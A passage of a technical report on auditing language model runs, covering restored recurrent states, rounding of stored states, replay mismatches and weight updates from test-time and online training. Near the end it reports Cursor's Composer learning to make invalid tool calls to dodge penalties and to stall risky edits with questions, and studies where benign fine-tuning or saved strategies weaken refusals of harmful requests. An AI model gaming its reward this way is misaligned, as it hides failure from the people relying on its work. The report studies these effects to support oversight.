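Young tried a variant that adds a learned matrix to the state at every token, which raised the score by 27.1 points. A longer log can't remove the matrix's effect, because the software adds the matrix again at each step. Young also mentions earlier work by Pióro and colleagues, who blended states that a Mamba model had reached after reading examples of different tasks and found that the blends improved its performance. A learned or blended state might not correspond to any text. If it doesn't, the auditor needs the state itself,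 because starting from a zero state and rerunning everything the model has ever read wouldn't reproduce it.

### Restored states and trimmed logs

Serving software routinely restores saved states, usually without causing problems for an auditor. Wang and Wang's system copies the recurrent state after each finished turn and indexes the copy by the text that produced it, in pages of 16 tokens. The server restores the copy only when a new request begins with the same text, so the new request's log still contains the whole history.

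If an application instead stores the state under a user's name and sends only the latest message, the auditor needs either the logs of all earlier sessions or the state that the application loaded.

A log can also omit tokens at its start or end. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) reports that adding one end-of-text marker at the start of the input greatly improves the model's performance, especially in its smallest version. The effect on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small transformer, was weaker. Users never see this marker, and logging software that stores only readable text might drop it.

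The same risk applies to chat templates, the fixed tokens that software adds around each message to show who is speaking. Wang and Wang point out that when a user sends a new message, the software formats the earlier conversation again, and the result can differ from the original where the previous turn ended. An auditor who rebuilds a transcript from the messages on a user's screen may therefore replay slightly different text from what the model received, so the log has to contain the exact tokens.

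## Rounding and serving choices that change the state

An auditor who has the exact tokens and the right starting state can still compute a different state from the one the model used, because servers may round the state when they store it. Serving software usually calculates each update in 32-bit numbers, but it can save the result in 16 bits or fewer to reduce memory traffic. The final state depends on the number format, the rounding rule and how often the server rounds, which are not recorded in a transcript.

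### Why errors in a stored state build up

A developer who stores a model's weights in fewer bits rounds each weight once, and a server rounds each KV cache entry once, when it writes the entry. But a server that keeps a recurrent state in low precision updates the state and rounds it again at each decode step, so the next update starts from a state that already contains rounding error.

For a Mamba-2 layer with fixed inputs, Liou and colleagues write D_t for the difference between the stored state and the exact one after token t:

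```
D_t = a_t D_(t-1) + e_t
```

Here a_t is the decay factor and e_t is the new rounding error. With a constant decay factor a, errors that average b settle at a total of b / (1 - a). Independent errors that average zero partly cancel, and if each has a typical size of sigma, their total settles at a typical size of sigma / sqrt(1 - a^2). If a is 0.999, the total from biased errors is 1,000 times b and the typical total from zero-average errors is about 22 times sigma, so a small bias can produce a far larger total error than larger random errors do.

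### One number under three rounding rules

A storage step is the gap between two neighbouring values that a number format can hold. Suppose one number in the state starts at zero, doesn't decay, and should rise by 0.3 of a step at each token. After 100 tokens, it should have risen by 30 steps.

Round-to-nearest stores the closest available value. If each update should raise a number by 0.3 of a step, the server rounds the result back down to the starting value every time, so after 100 updates the number is 30 steps too low. If each update should raise it by 0.6 of a step, the server rounds up to the next full step every time, and the number ends 40 steps too high.

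Stochastic rounding rounds an update of 0.3 steps up to one step with a probability of 30% and down to zero with a probability of 70%. If each of 100 tokens adds 0.3 steps before rounding, the number rises by 30 steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 steps (the square root of 100 x 0.3 x 0.7).

Khilar proposes the Weyl dither, which replaces the random draws with a deterministic, evenly spread sequence. The sequence consists of the fractional parts of multiples of 0.618..., a number related to the golden ratio, and begins 0.618, 0.236, 0.854. In this example, the server rounds up whenever the value is 0.7 or more, which happens 3 times in the first 10 tokens and 31 times in the first 100.

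| Rule | Steps risen after 100 tokens | Error | Same result on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 0 | 30 too low | Yes |
| Stochastic rounding | Usually 25 to 35 | Zero on average, with a spread of 4.6 | Only with the same random numbers |
| Weyl dither | 31 | 1 too high | Yes |

The gap between the rules grows with the length of the text. After 10,000 tokens, round-to-nearest would be 3,000 steps off, while stochastic rounding would have a spread of about 46 steps.

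When updates are larger than a storage step, round-to-nearest loses none of them, and Khilar calculates that its mean squared error per write is half that of stochastic rounding. Round-to-nearest can therefore look better than stochastic rounding in a short test but worse in a long one.

Rounding can also stop a layer from forgetting. The 16-bit format bf16 keeps only 8 significant bits, and the gap between neighbouring values it can store grows with their size. Weng, Chen and Liu (2026) report in *Lost in Rounding* that round-to-nearest in bf16 erases changes smaller than about 1/512 of the stored value. An entry with a decay factor of 0.999 should lose a thousandth of its content at each token, which is below that threshold. In their simulation of a single value that receives no new writes, decay this slow stops completely. A bf16 state might therefore keep an old starting value that the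 layer's formula would have cleared. Weng and colleagues offer the simulation only as an illustration, since it does not predict which parts of a real model matter.

### What each rule means for replay

With stochastic rounding, the state is a random function of the tokens, even if the model always chooses the most likely token. Two runs of the example on the same tokens would typically end about 6.5 steps apart. The induction from tokens to state therefore fails, because it assumed a deterministic update. It holds again if the random numbers are logged, because the update is deterministic once they are counted as inputs.

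One seed per conversation may not be enough to repeat a run. In Weng and colleagues' software, the server draws a fresh seed at every decode step. A faster version mixes that seed with each number's position in the server's state cache, and that position presumably depends on the conversation's memory slot. To repeat such a run, an auditor would need every seed, the slot and the random number generator's code.

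With round-to-nearest, the same inputs always give the same stored value, so the state is a fixed function of the tokens for a given number format and kernel. However, an auditor can easily get the format wrong. Weng and colleagues report that when a Qwen3.5 model's configuration file doesn't specify a state format, version 0.33 of vLLM uses the format of the model's weights, usually bf16, while version 0.5.21 of SGLang uses 32 bits. If someone fine-tunes the model and drops the line that specifies the format, that omission changes how the model runs, separately from any change to its weights.

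Published documents can also give conflicting precisions for the same model's state. *Nemotron 3 Super* (NVIDIA, 2026) lists a 16-bit state for the version of the model with 4-bit weights, but Liou and colleagues found that the released configuration file for that version sets the state to 32 bits.

For formats with very few bits, even the format's name doesn't fully specify how the state is rounded. In INT8, an 8-bit integer format, groups of numbers share a scale, and developers can group a state matrix by row or by column. Nazari, Tumma and colleagues (2026), in *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think*, tested both with stochastic rounding and measured how much worse the model predicted each token than with a 32-bit state. For Qwen3.5-9B, the median loss rose by 0.0001 with one scale per row and by 0.88 with one per column. For Nemotron-H 8B, an older NVIDIA hybrid,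 it rose by 0.0001 and 6.5. Both settings fit the description "INT8 with stochastic rounding", but using one scale per column made both models much worse at predicting text.

How often the server rounds the state also matters. ReplaySSM, the method of Liou and colleagues, rewrites the stored state once every 16 tokens instead of at every token. In Qwen3.5-4B with an 8-bit state, rewriting every 64 tokens instead of every token cut the KL divergence relative to a 32-bit state about tenfold at 128,000 tokens. If the server also uses speculative decoding, the timing of these rewrites depends on how many drafted tokens the large model accepted. The transcript shows the accepted text but not how it was split across drafts, so two servers with the same format and rule can round at different tokens.

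Keeping the state in 32 bits removes most of the rounding error but doesn't guarantee an exact replay. Liou and colleagues compared pairs of runs with 32-bit states that differed only in how the software launched work on the graphics processor. In Nemotron 3 Super and Qwen3.5-122B, the KL divergence between paired runs was about 0.01 to 0.03. The recurrent state may not be the cause, because both models also have 4-bit weights and route tokens between many sub-networks, and ordinary transformers show similar variation.

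### Low bias without random numbers

An operator doesn't have to choose between a drifting state and a random one. Khilar compared the three rules on five small models, using 8-bit integers, 8-bit floating-point numbers and bf16. The Weyl dither had a lower KL divergence from the 32-bit model than stochastic rounding in all 15 combinations, by 11% to 49%, with a median of 31%. The bf16 results, in thousandths, were:

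| Model | Round-to-nearest | Stochastic rounding | Weyl dither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 130M | 1.98 | 0.215 | 0.129 |
| Mamba-1 370M | 1.64 | 0.157 | 0.095 |
| Mamba-2 130M | 3.55 | 0.707 | 0.358 |
| Granite 4.0-H 350M | 1.15 | 1.74 | 1.24 |
| Granite 4.0-H 1B | 0.426 | 0.542 | 0.375 |

Round-to-nearest did much worse on the pure Mamba models, but it was the best rule for the smaller Granite hybrid. These tests covered 1,024 rounded positions for the Mamba models and only 512 for the Granite models. Khilar then tested three hybrids over 4,096 decode steps. Round-to-nearest got worse relative to the dither in all six combinations of model and format, and ended up worse than the dither in five. In Falcon-H1 0.5B with a bf16 state, round-to-nearest's KL divergence ended 418 times higher than the dither's. The dither did better than stochastic rounding throughout.

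Most of the dither's benefit comes from the entries with the longest memory. Khilar applied dither to the quarter of entries with the longest memory and stochastic rounding to the rest, which kept 75% to 87% of the full gain. This fits the formula for accumulated error, in which slow decay gives errors more time to add up.

An auditor can replay the dither without a record of random draws, but must know the sequence, the offset assigned to each entry and the step at which counting began. Otherwise, the replay will round different tokens up. With a multiplier very close to one half, the dither caused about 40 times as much damage as stochastic rounding. Calculating the sequence in 32-bit numbers made many entries round in step, and by 32,000 tokens the dither appeared worse than stochastic rounding.

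The largest model Khilar tested had 1.4 billion parameters, and the comparisons used fixed texts. In text that the models generated, Khilar detected no difference in quality between the dither and stochastic rounding. The results are good evidence that a deterministic rule can keep bias low, but weaker evidence that users of a large model would notice the improvement.

### Longer answers from Nemotron 3 Super

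NVIDIA found that rounding the state could change how much a model writes. *Nemotron 3 Super* compared a 32-bit state with an FP16 state on an early version of the model of that name. FP16 is a 16-bit format with finer steps than bf16. The comparison used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks. Each result averages eight attempts per problem.

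| Weights and activations | State storage | LiveCodeBench accuracy | LiveCodeBench tokens per answer | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 32-bit | 72.9% | 21,769 | baseline |
| 16-bit | FP16, round-to-nearest | 73.2% | 29,812 | +37% |
| 16-bit | FP16, stochastic rounding | 72.0% | 21,392 | -2% |
| 8-bit | FP16, round-to-nearest | 73.1% | 30,536 | +40% |
| 8-bit | FP16, stochastic rounding | 72.6% | 22,159 | +2% |
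| 8-bit | 16-bit integers with shared scales | 72.2% | 22,406 | +3% |

Round-to-nearest made the answers 37% to 40% longer, with almost no change in accuracy. On SciCode, where answers averaged only about 3,700 tokens, the increase was 2% to 3%. The difference is consistent with an error that builds up over thousands of steps, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

NVIDIA attributes the extra length to the bias of round-to-nearest. It chose FP16 with stochastic rounding for the model because this method needs no shared scales and NVIDIA's newer processors support it in hardware. The quality of the random numbers also affected the results. With a generator setting that required less computation, answers were 11% longer than the baseline and accuracy fell to 70.1%.

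The integer format in the last row also kept answers close to their normal length, and NVIDIA presents it as a way to increase precision rather than add randomness. An operator who wants reproducible states could therefore use it or Khilar's dither instead of stochastic rounding.

### Six hybrid models with a bf16 state

Weng and colleagues at PayPal tested the effect on six open hybrid models. They gave each model 590 mathematics problems, 500 from the standard MATH-500 test and 90 from recent competitions. They changed only the format of the recurrent state between runs and limited each answer to 32,768 tokens. For five of the models, they also tested stochastic rounding in bf16, which uses the same amount of memory as round-to-nearest.

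In the table, "capped" counts the answers that reached the token limit. Each group of three numbers gives the results for a 32-bit state, bf16 with round-to-nearest, and bf16 with stochastic rounding.

| Model | Change in length with bf16 round-to-nearest | Capped | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | +20% | 1 / 31 / 0 | 89.3 / 88.8 / 89.7 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | +19% | 0 / 17 / 0 | 90.0 / 90.5 / 90.3 |
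| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | +8% | 36 / 81 / 41 | 92.5 / 87.3 / 92.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +27% | 118 / 223 / 111 | 85.6 / 70.8 / 87.6 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | +7% | 16 / 24 / 15 | 95.9 / 94.6 / 96.1 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | +1% | 26 / 27 / not tested | 92.9 / 93.4 / not tested |

Five models reasoned longer with round-to-nearest, and accuracy fell clearly in two of them. Qwen3.5-9B lost almost 15 points because some answers ran out of tokens. On all 112 problems that it solved only with the 32-bit state, its bf16 answer had reached the token limit. Weng and colleagues also ran two models without sampling, always taking the most likely token. Answers were again longer, by 21% for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 and 17% for Qwen3.5-9B, so random sampling doesn't explain the effect.

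Weng and colleagues tested whether Qwen3.5-9B just needed more tokens. They took the 268 problems on which it had reached the limit in either format and reran them from the beginning with a limit of 128,000 tokens. Accuracy over all 590 problems was then 93.6% with the 32-bit state and 86.6% with bf16, so the higher limit closed about half the gap. With bf16, 93 answers were still unfinished, compared with 44 for the 32-bit state, and 79 of the 93 had ended in exact repetition. Rounding had made this model reason longer on some problems before finishing and loop until it reached the limit on others.

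Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 had only the first problem. Of the 31 answers that reached the original limit only with bf16, 30 finished when the limit was raised. Overall accuracy was then almost the same in both formats, so an operator would mainly notice a higher bill.

Stochastic rounding brought answer length, capped answers and accuracy back to about their 32-bit levels in four of the five affected models. Stochastic rounding uses the same number of bits as round-to-nearest, so this result suggests that bias is the main cause and coarse resolution a smaller one. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B recovered only partly. Its accuracy returned to 92.2%, but its answers stayed about 5% longer, and Weng and colleagues couldn't identify why.

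They found no effect in Falcon-H1R-7B and have no explanation for that either. That model runs attention and Mamba-2 side by side in every layer, but so does the much smaller Falcon-H1 0.5B, in which Khilar measured a large error from round-to-nearest. The layout alone therefore doesn't seem to protect a model, and an auditor can't assume that one hybrid will react like another.

Two of the models were also tested on 175 programming problems, with two attempts at each. With bf16 round-to-nearest, the share of attempts that passed fell from 58.3% to 45.7% for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 and from 46.3% to 32.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. Stochastic rounding raised it to 59.4% and 45.4%. Among finished attempts alone, the pass rate was higher with bf16 round-to-nearest, but that comparison is misleading because it leaves out the unfinished attempts, which were mostly on harder problems.

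The experiments used one serving program and one type of graphics processor, and most settings had a single run. Weng and colleagues wrote down their main predictions beforehand, but in their own notebook, without an outside record of the date. Still, the comparisons are paired, the effect recurs in five models, and NVIDIA had seen the same pattern in FP16. Weng and colleagues also cite a separate study, LeapQuant, in which keeping the state in bf16 lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score on a mathematics competition from 87.9% to 72.1%. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that rounding the state can substantially change a model's output, at least for long reasoning.

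### States with eight bits or fewer

Liou and colleagues tried to keep rounding errors out of the update. Their method can store two copies of the state: a low-precision copy, from which the model calculates most of its outputs, and a higher-precision copy, which carries the state forward. Every 16 tokens, the software updates the higher-precision copy and makes a new low-precision copy from it, so errors in the low-precision copy don't accumulate.

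When Qwen3.5-4B processed books with its state stored in 4 bits, its outputs diverged from those it produced with an ordinary 32-bit state. At 128,000 tokens, the KL divergence was 0.136 with a single 4-bit state, but only 0.0038, about 36 times lower, when the model read from a 4-bit copy while a 32-bit copy carried the state forward.

They also measured accuracy on MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and the hardest problems in MATH. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a 32-bit state, in percentage points averaged over four models. In every row, the copy of the state that feeds later updates uses stochastic rounding.

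| State storage | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | MATH level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit copy | -0.09 | -2.02 | 0.00 |
| One 8-bit copy | -0.24 | -1.05 | +0.01 |
| One 4-bit copy | -5.88 | -13.05 | -10.92 |
| 4-bit copy for reading, 16-bit copy for updates | -0.15 | -2.36 | -0.10 |

Stochastic rounding didn't fix the single 4-bit copy, because the random errors it introduced were too large. Losses also varied by model and by question, which the averages don't show. Nemotron-3-Nano-4B lost 42 points on the MATH problems, while Qwen3.5-4B lost less than 2. Nemotron 3 Super lost at most 2 points on the half of the GPQA-Diamond questions that normally need shorter answers, and more than 20 points on the rest.

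In this study too, round-to-nearest often looked better at first. With a single 4-bit state, its KL divergence after 1,000 tokens was about half that of stochastic rounding in all four models. Later it usually did worse, and in both Qwen3.5 models the state eventually overflowed and no longer contained usable numbers.

Nazari and colleagues found a less consistent difference between the rules over 2,048 tokens of fixed text. In three large hybrids, with one scale per row, stochastic rounding caused less damage than round-to-nearest at 8 and 6 bits. In their own 1.3-billion-parameter research models, stochastic rounding at 6 bits was better for one design and worse for three. In Qwen3.5-9B at 4 bits, it caused about three times as much damage as round-to-nearest. Since the other studies found that round-to-nearest gets worse as a text gets longer, these results don't show which rule would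 be better over a long answer.

With stochastic rounding and an 8-bit state, the three large hybrids' scores changed by less than one point on four of five benchmarks. On AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3.5-9B fell from 82.3% to 79.5%, Nemotron-H from 51.2% to 48.4%, and Kimi-Linear from 63.6% to 62.6%. The paper's title fairly describes its accuracy results except those on AIME, where answers were longest and rounding errors had the most time to build up.

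### Why feeding back a finished transcript can give the wrong state

If a server keeps the model's state in low precision, replaying a run by processing the finished transcript in parallel as a prompt may not reproduce the state in which the model wrote its answer.

The mismatch arises because servers round the state more often in decode than in prefill. In Weng and colleagues' experiments, prefill wrote the state to memory once per prompt, while decode wrote it up to 32,768 times. Khilar and Liou and colleagues likewise computed the prompt's state at full precision and rounded only during decode. Suppose a model reads a short prompt and writes 30,000 tokens. The original server rounds the state about 30,000 times. If an auditor submits the whole text to a server that processes prompts in pieces of 8,192 tokens, that server rounds the state about four times.

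In the earlier example, the number that should have risen by 30 steps stayed at 0 when the server used round-to-nearest during decode. If an auditor replays the same 100 tokens in one piece through prefill, the model calculates 30 at full precision and stores 30. The auditor's result then differs from the server's, even though the tokens, weights, starting state, format and rounding rule are all the same.

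The replayed state will usually be more accurate than the original, which could mislead an investigation. Suppose Qwen3.5-9B gets stuck in a loop while running with a bf16 state. An auditor who loads the transcript by prefill gives the model a state without most of the accumulated error. The model may then escape the loop, and the auditor might treat the original loop as a rare accident. However, the repeated text is still in the prompt and may keep the loop going. This scenario is inferred from how the servers store the state, not from an experiment on replayed transcripts.

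The measurements on fixed text give some idea of how large the mismatch could be, because they compare a state rounded during decode with an unrounded one after the same tokens. For the single 4-bit state in Qwen3.5-4B, the KL divergence is 0.136, so by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any set of next tokens can differ by at most about 26 percentage points on average. For the design with two copies, the limit is about 4 points. These limits apply to a single token, and actual differences may be much smaller.

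The same thing can happen within a live conversation. If the server still has the state when the user sends a new message, the model continues with its accumulated rounding errors, but if the server has discarded the state and reprocesses the conversation, most of those errors disappear. Unlike with the approximate caches described earlier, the server here recomputes the state from the complete text.

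An auditor can avoid the mismatch by repeating the original phases, running prefill on the prompt and then decoding the answer one token at a time while replacing each sampled token with the logged one. Liou and colleagues used this technique on books to measure the effects of rounding, as did Khilar. It is slower than running prefill on the whole transcript. The auditor must also know which tokens the model wrote and which it read, because text such as a web page that arrives halfway through an agent's run normally goes through prefill. With stochastic rounding, the auditor also needs the original random numbers.

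### Changed distributions and changed conduct

Rounding seems to rarely affect how well a model does its job. Nemotron 3 Super solved as many programming problems with rounding as without it, though its answers were 37% longer. Liou and colleagues could not distinguish 16-bit and 8-bit states from a 32-bit state by accuracy, given the noise in their benchmarks. Unchanged accuracy may be enough for an operator who only needs correct answers to short questions.

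Equal scores aren't enough for an auditor, because they can hide different behaviour. In this case, the answers were more than a third longer. A few hundred problems are also too few to reveal a change in a rare behaviour. Accuracy can change suddenly, too. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's score depended heavily on whether its longer answers fitted within the limit.

But a changed distribution doesn't necessarily change the model's behavior either. Weng and colleagues sorted the recurrent heads of Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 into eight equal groups by how quickly they decay. The slowest group accounted for 49% of the KL divergence that the bf16 state caused late in a text. Yet when they used stochastic rounding for that group alone, the model's answers stayed as long as before. Using it for the next two groups, which accounted for 37% and 15%, removed essentially all of the extra length. An engineer relying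 on KL divergence on fixed text would have targeted the wrong part of the model.

Nazari and colleagues report that a similar measure, the increase in loss on fixed text, correlates with the accuracy of generated answers. The two findings are compatible, because a measure can track overall damage without showing which part of the state causes a particular behaviour. In Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, the extra length seemed to come from heads throughout the model, so the result for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 may not be typical.

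The reasoning text also changed. With bf16 round-to-nearest, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 used "Alternatively" 1.39 times per 1,000 tokens, up from 1.14, on problems it finished in both formats. Phrases such as "Let me check" also became more common, while "Wait" and "Hmm" did not. This suggests the model considered other approaches and checked its work more often, which would be a change in how it reasons as well as how long it takes.

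Rounding the state can change a model's conduct, including how long it reasons, how often it loops and how accurate it is. These measurements don't show whether rounding also changes how often a model refuses a harmful request, deceives a user or takes an action without permission.

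## Weight updates that outlast a conversation

A server usually discards a recurrent state, including any rounding error in it, when the conversation ends. Some systems also learn from use by changing the model's weights, and those changes can persist into later conversations. To replay a later conversation, an auditor then has to know how the earlier ones changed the weights, but the later transcript doesn't contain those conversations.

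### How long learned weights last

Learning during use can last for one sequence, for as long as one person uses the system, or indefinitely for everyone who uses it.

| Lifetime of the change | Example | Whose text shaped the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One sequence or task | TTT-E2E and In-Place TTT | The text in the transcript |
| Kept for one user | A personal assistant that trains on its owner's chats (hypothetical) | That user's earlier conversations |
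| Shared among users | A coding model that its developer retrains on customers' reactions | Many other people's conversations |

If weight changes persist for a user or for everyone, text from other conversations affects the model's behaviour. The same problem can arise in a design that resets its weights, if the developer keeps retraining the values they reset to.

### The same conversations in a different order

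The order in which a model learns from earlier conversations matters, so having all of them is not enough to determine its state. For example, the delta rule moves a memory's prediction for a key towards the right value, so each update depends on what the memory already predicts.

Suppose a memory has two weights that start at zero, no decay and a step size of 1. One conversation trains it to return 1 for the key (1, 0), and another trains it to return 0 for the key (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1, so after each update the memory returns exactly the right value for the key it was just trained on.

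```
One order:
  key (1, 0), value 1:      predicts 0,   weights become (1, 0)
  key (0.6, 0.8), value 0:  predicts 0.6, weights become (0.64, -0.48)

Reverse order:
  key (0.6, 0.8), value 0:  predicts 0,   weights stay at (0, 0)
  key (1, 0), value 1:      predicts 0,   weights become (1, 0)
```

The memory returns 0.64 for the query (1, 0) in the first case and 1 in the second. The two keys aren't at right angles, so correcting the memory's output for one also changes its output for the other. If they were at right angles, the order would make no difference.

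Repetition reduces the effect in this example. If the memory goes through both lessons n times in the first order, its answer to (1, 0) is 1 - 0.36^n, which is 0.95 after three passes. A system that learns from each conversation once doesn't get this benefit.

A transcript lists its tokens in order, so their order within one conversation is known. But thousands of people may use a shared model at the same time, and the training software may process their conversations in a different order from the one in which they took place. An auditor therefore needs a record of the training order, which timestamps on the conversations may not provide.

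### Fine-tuning for a single task

Test-time fine-tuning applies ordinary training methods to a finished model while it is in use. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, tested it on ARC, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows between two and seven pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The method has four steps:

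1. Software hides the answer to one of the example pairs and uses the remaining pairs as worked examples, which makes a practice puzzle. It does this for each pair in turn.
2. It makes more practice puzzles by shuffling the examples and by flipping, rotating or recolouring the grids, up to a limit of 250.
3. It trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model's own, on these practice puzzles.
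4. The model solves the real puzzle with the adapter in place, and the next puzzle starts again from the original weights.

On 80 puzzles, this raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model from 5% to 29%. An 8-billion-parameter model went from 18.3% to 47.1% on the full public test. Both models had already trained on artificial puzzles of the same kind. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, a model without that preparation improved from 50.5% to 57.8%.

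The adapter lasts for only one task, but the task's text doesn't fully determine it. For BIG-Bench Hard, the software trained the adapter on 40 random shuffles of the examples. Shuffling affected accuracy, which was 55.7% with a single arrangement. The adapter's starting values can also be random. In *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (2025), an adapter is the product of two matrices, one of which starts with random numbers and the other with zeros. The product is zero at first, so two copies of the model with different random numbers behave identically until the first update and can differ after it.

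Akyürek and colleagues also trained one adapter on the examples from all the tasks together, so what the model learned from one task persisted and changed its answers on others. With the shared adapter, the model solved seven fewer of the 80 ARC puzzles than with separate adapters, but it was more accurate on BIG-Bench Hard. They suggest that ARC puzzles look alike but follow different rules, so their updates conflict, while many BIG-Bench Hard tasks help one another. For instance, training on logical deduction problems about ordering five objects also helped with problems about three.

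### Learning from a majority vote

Test-time reinforcement learning needs no worked examples. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and treated the most common answer as correct. They then trained the model on 32 of these responses, rewarding those that agreed with the majority. Training went through the whole benchmark 10 to 80 times, so what the model learned from one question stayed in its weights for the next.

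The method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics competition, from 12.9% to 40.2%. But the vote can pick a wrong answer, which the method then rewards. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how that answer's share of the vote can then grow from round to round.

Suppose an auditor has a transcript of each question and the answer that the user finally received. That record leaves out most of what determined the weights:

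- The order of the questions, and how the software grouped them into batches.
- The random seeds, which determined the sampled answers and which of them the software used for training.
- The optimiser's state. Zuo and colleagues used AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight and uses them in the next update.
- The discarded answers. All 64 responses counted in the vote, but the user needs only one, and the software trained on only half of them.

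The last item can be very large. A training run on AIME 2024 that makes 80 passes over 30 questions, with 64 responses per question on each pass, generates about 150,000 responses.

Random sampling can also change what the model learns. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a vote reduces a varied pool of responses to a single label. Suppose a model gives one answer 52% of the time and another 48%. In a vote among 64 sampled responses, the less likely answer wins outright in about one run in three. Training then makes the winning answer more likely, so two copies that began with identical weights can come to favour different answers to the same question.

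### Effects beyond the training task

Training on one set of questions can improve a model's answers to others. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark, its scores on the others also rose. An auditor therefore can't assume that earlier conversations on other subjects are irrelevant.

Changes in safety can spread in the same way. Khattar, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that majority-vote training tends to amplify whatever behaviour already dominates. A model that usually refuses the harmful requests it trains on refuses more often afterwards, and one that usually complies may comply more often. Training on mathematics alone left two small models about as likely to comply with harmful requests as before.

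But harmless training text can also change how a model responds to harmful requests. In a later version of the study, Khattar and colleagues added ordinary instructions to the mathematics questions. All five models they tested then complied with harmful requests more often, by 2 to 16 percentage points. They suggest that rewarding a model for following instructions makes it more compliant in general. *Test-Time Training Undermines Existing Safety Guardrails*, also from 2026, reports that safety training can weaken when a model updates its weights during use.

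Ordinary fine-tuning has been studied more extensively, and the research shows that the direction of the change is hard to predict. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 harmless questions and answers with help from an AI model and translated them into eight other languages. They fine-tuned six small models on each version, then gave the resulting models 440 harmful requests. Including repeats and other settings, they evaluated 357 models.

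After one pass through the Portuguese data, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Training in another language generally made the same model less compliant in English. Qwen3-0.6B became less compliant in almost every setting, perhaps because fine-tuning had damaged such a small model. The changes did not consistently follow scores on a general knowledge test, so an operator can't take stable capability scores as a sign that safety is unchanged.

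The training was fairly aggressive, but Hawkins and colleagues still saw safety change with a gentler setting. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) found a similar effect in guard models, which screen other models' inputs and outputs. Harmless fine-tuning raised the overall share of successful attacks from 9.2% to 17.1%. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this loss of safety as its starting point and tests defences on models fine-tuned to do school mathematics, classify news or judge the tone of film reviews.

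In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied models that invent their own programming tasks and train on them. They measured safety in two 7-billion-parameter models every 10 steps over 200 training steps, and it declined gradually in both. Each update could therefore look harmless by itself even though the total change was substantial.

Most of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and fine-tuning on 1,000 prepared examples differs from learning from live conversations. The studies don't measure how safety changes in designs that reset, such as TTT-E2E, but they give auditors good reason not to assume that harmless conversations leave a model's conduct unchanged.

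### Memories stored as text

An assistant can appear to learn about its user without any change to its weights, for example by saving notes from earlier conversations and adding them to later prompts. A full transcript includes those notes.

Text memories can still change a model's behavior substantially. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on a 480-billion-parameter model, work through three rounds of programming problems and write down useful strategies. With the same weights, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code when its prompt contained no strategies and 54.4% when it included them.

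This change is larger than most of those measured after weight updates, so learning in weights isn't necessarily more dangerous than learning in text, but it is harder to trace. When an agent learns in text, an auditor can read its strategies, delete one and rerun the agent to see whether the refusals return. A weight update mixes the effects of many conversations across millions of numbers, so an auditor can't remove one conversation's contribution by deleting a line.

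### Products that learn from use

Cursor, a company that makes programming software, has described two products whose model weights it updates based on how people use them. The first is Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains Tab's model on which suggestions users accept and reject. In a simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. The model maximizes its expected reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

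Cursor's Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. The company took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

The second product is Composer, a model that writes and edits code at a user's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards and uses them to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests and releases the new version if they show no significant decline.

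Some of these updates taught Composer things that Cursor didn't want. The training software originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call (a tool call is a request to do something such as read a file or run a command). The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, and it began to edit code less often. Cursor found both problems and changed the rewards. Jackson and colleagues don't report how often the unwanted behaviour occurred, but their account shows that learning from use has changed how a widely used product behaves.

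A user who talks to Composer in the morning and again in the evening might therefore get answers from different weights, shaped partly by thousands of other users' reactions. A model doesn't need a recurrent state for its weights to change this way. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes a later release, Composer 2.5, as a transformer.

Neither of Cursor's posts describes weights learned for an individual user. Jackson and colleagues say only that the company is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations or kinds of work. We can't tell from these posts what other companies do, although Jain wrote in September 2025 that most other providers released a new model only every few months. Concern about per-user weights therefore rests on what the technology makes possible, while learning in shared weights is already in use.

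### Whether versioned weights solve the problem

A developer might reply that updated weights can be saved and loaded like any others. If the developer saves every version and records in each log entry which version produced the answer, an auditor can load those weights and replay the transcript. The auditor doesn't need the earlier conversations, their order, the random seeds or the discarded answers, because the saved weights already include all their effects on behaviour.

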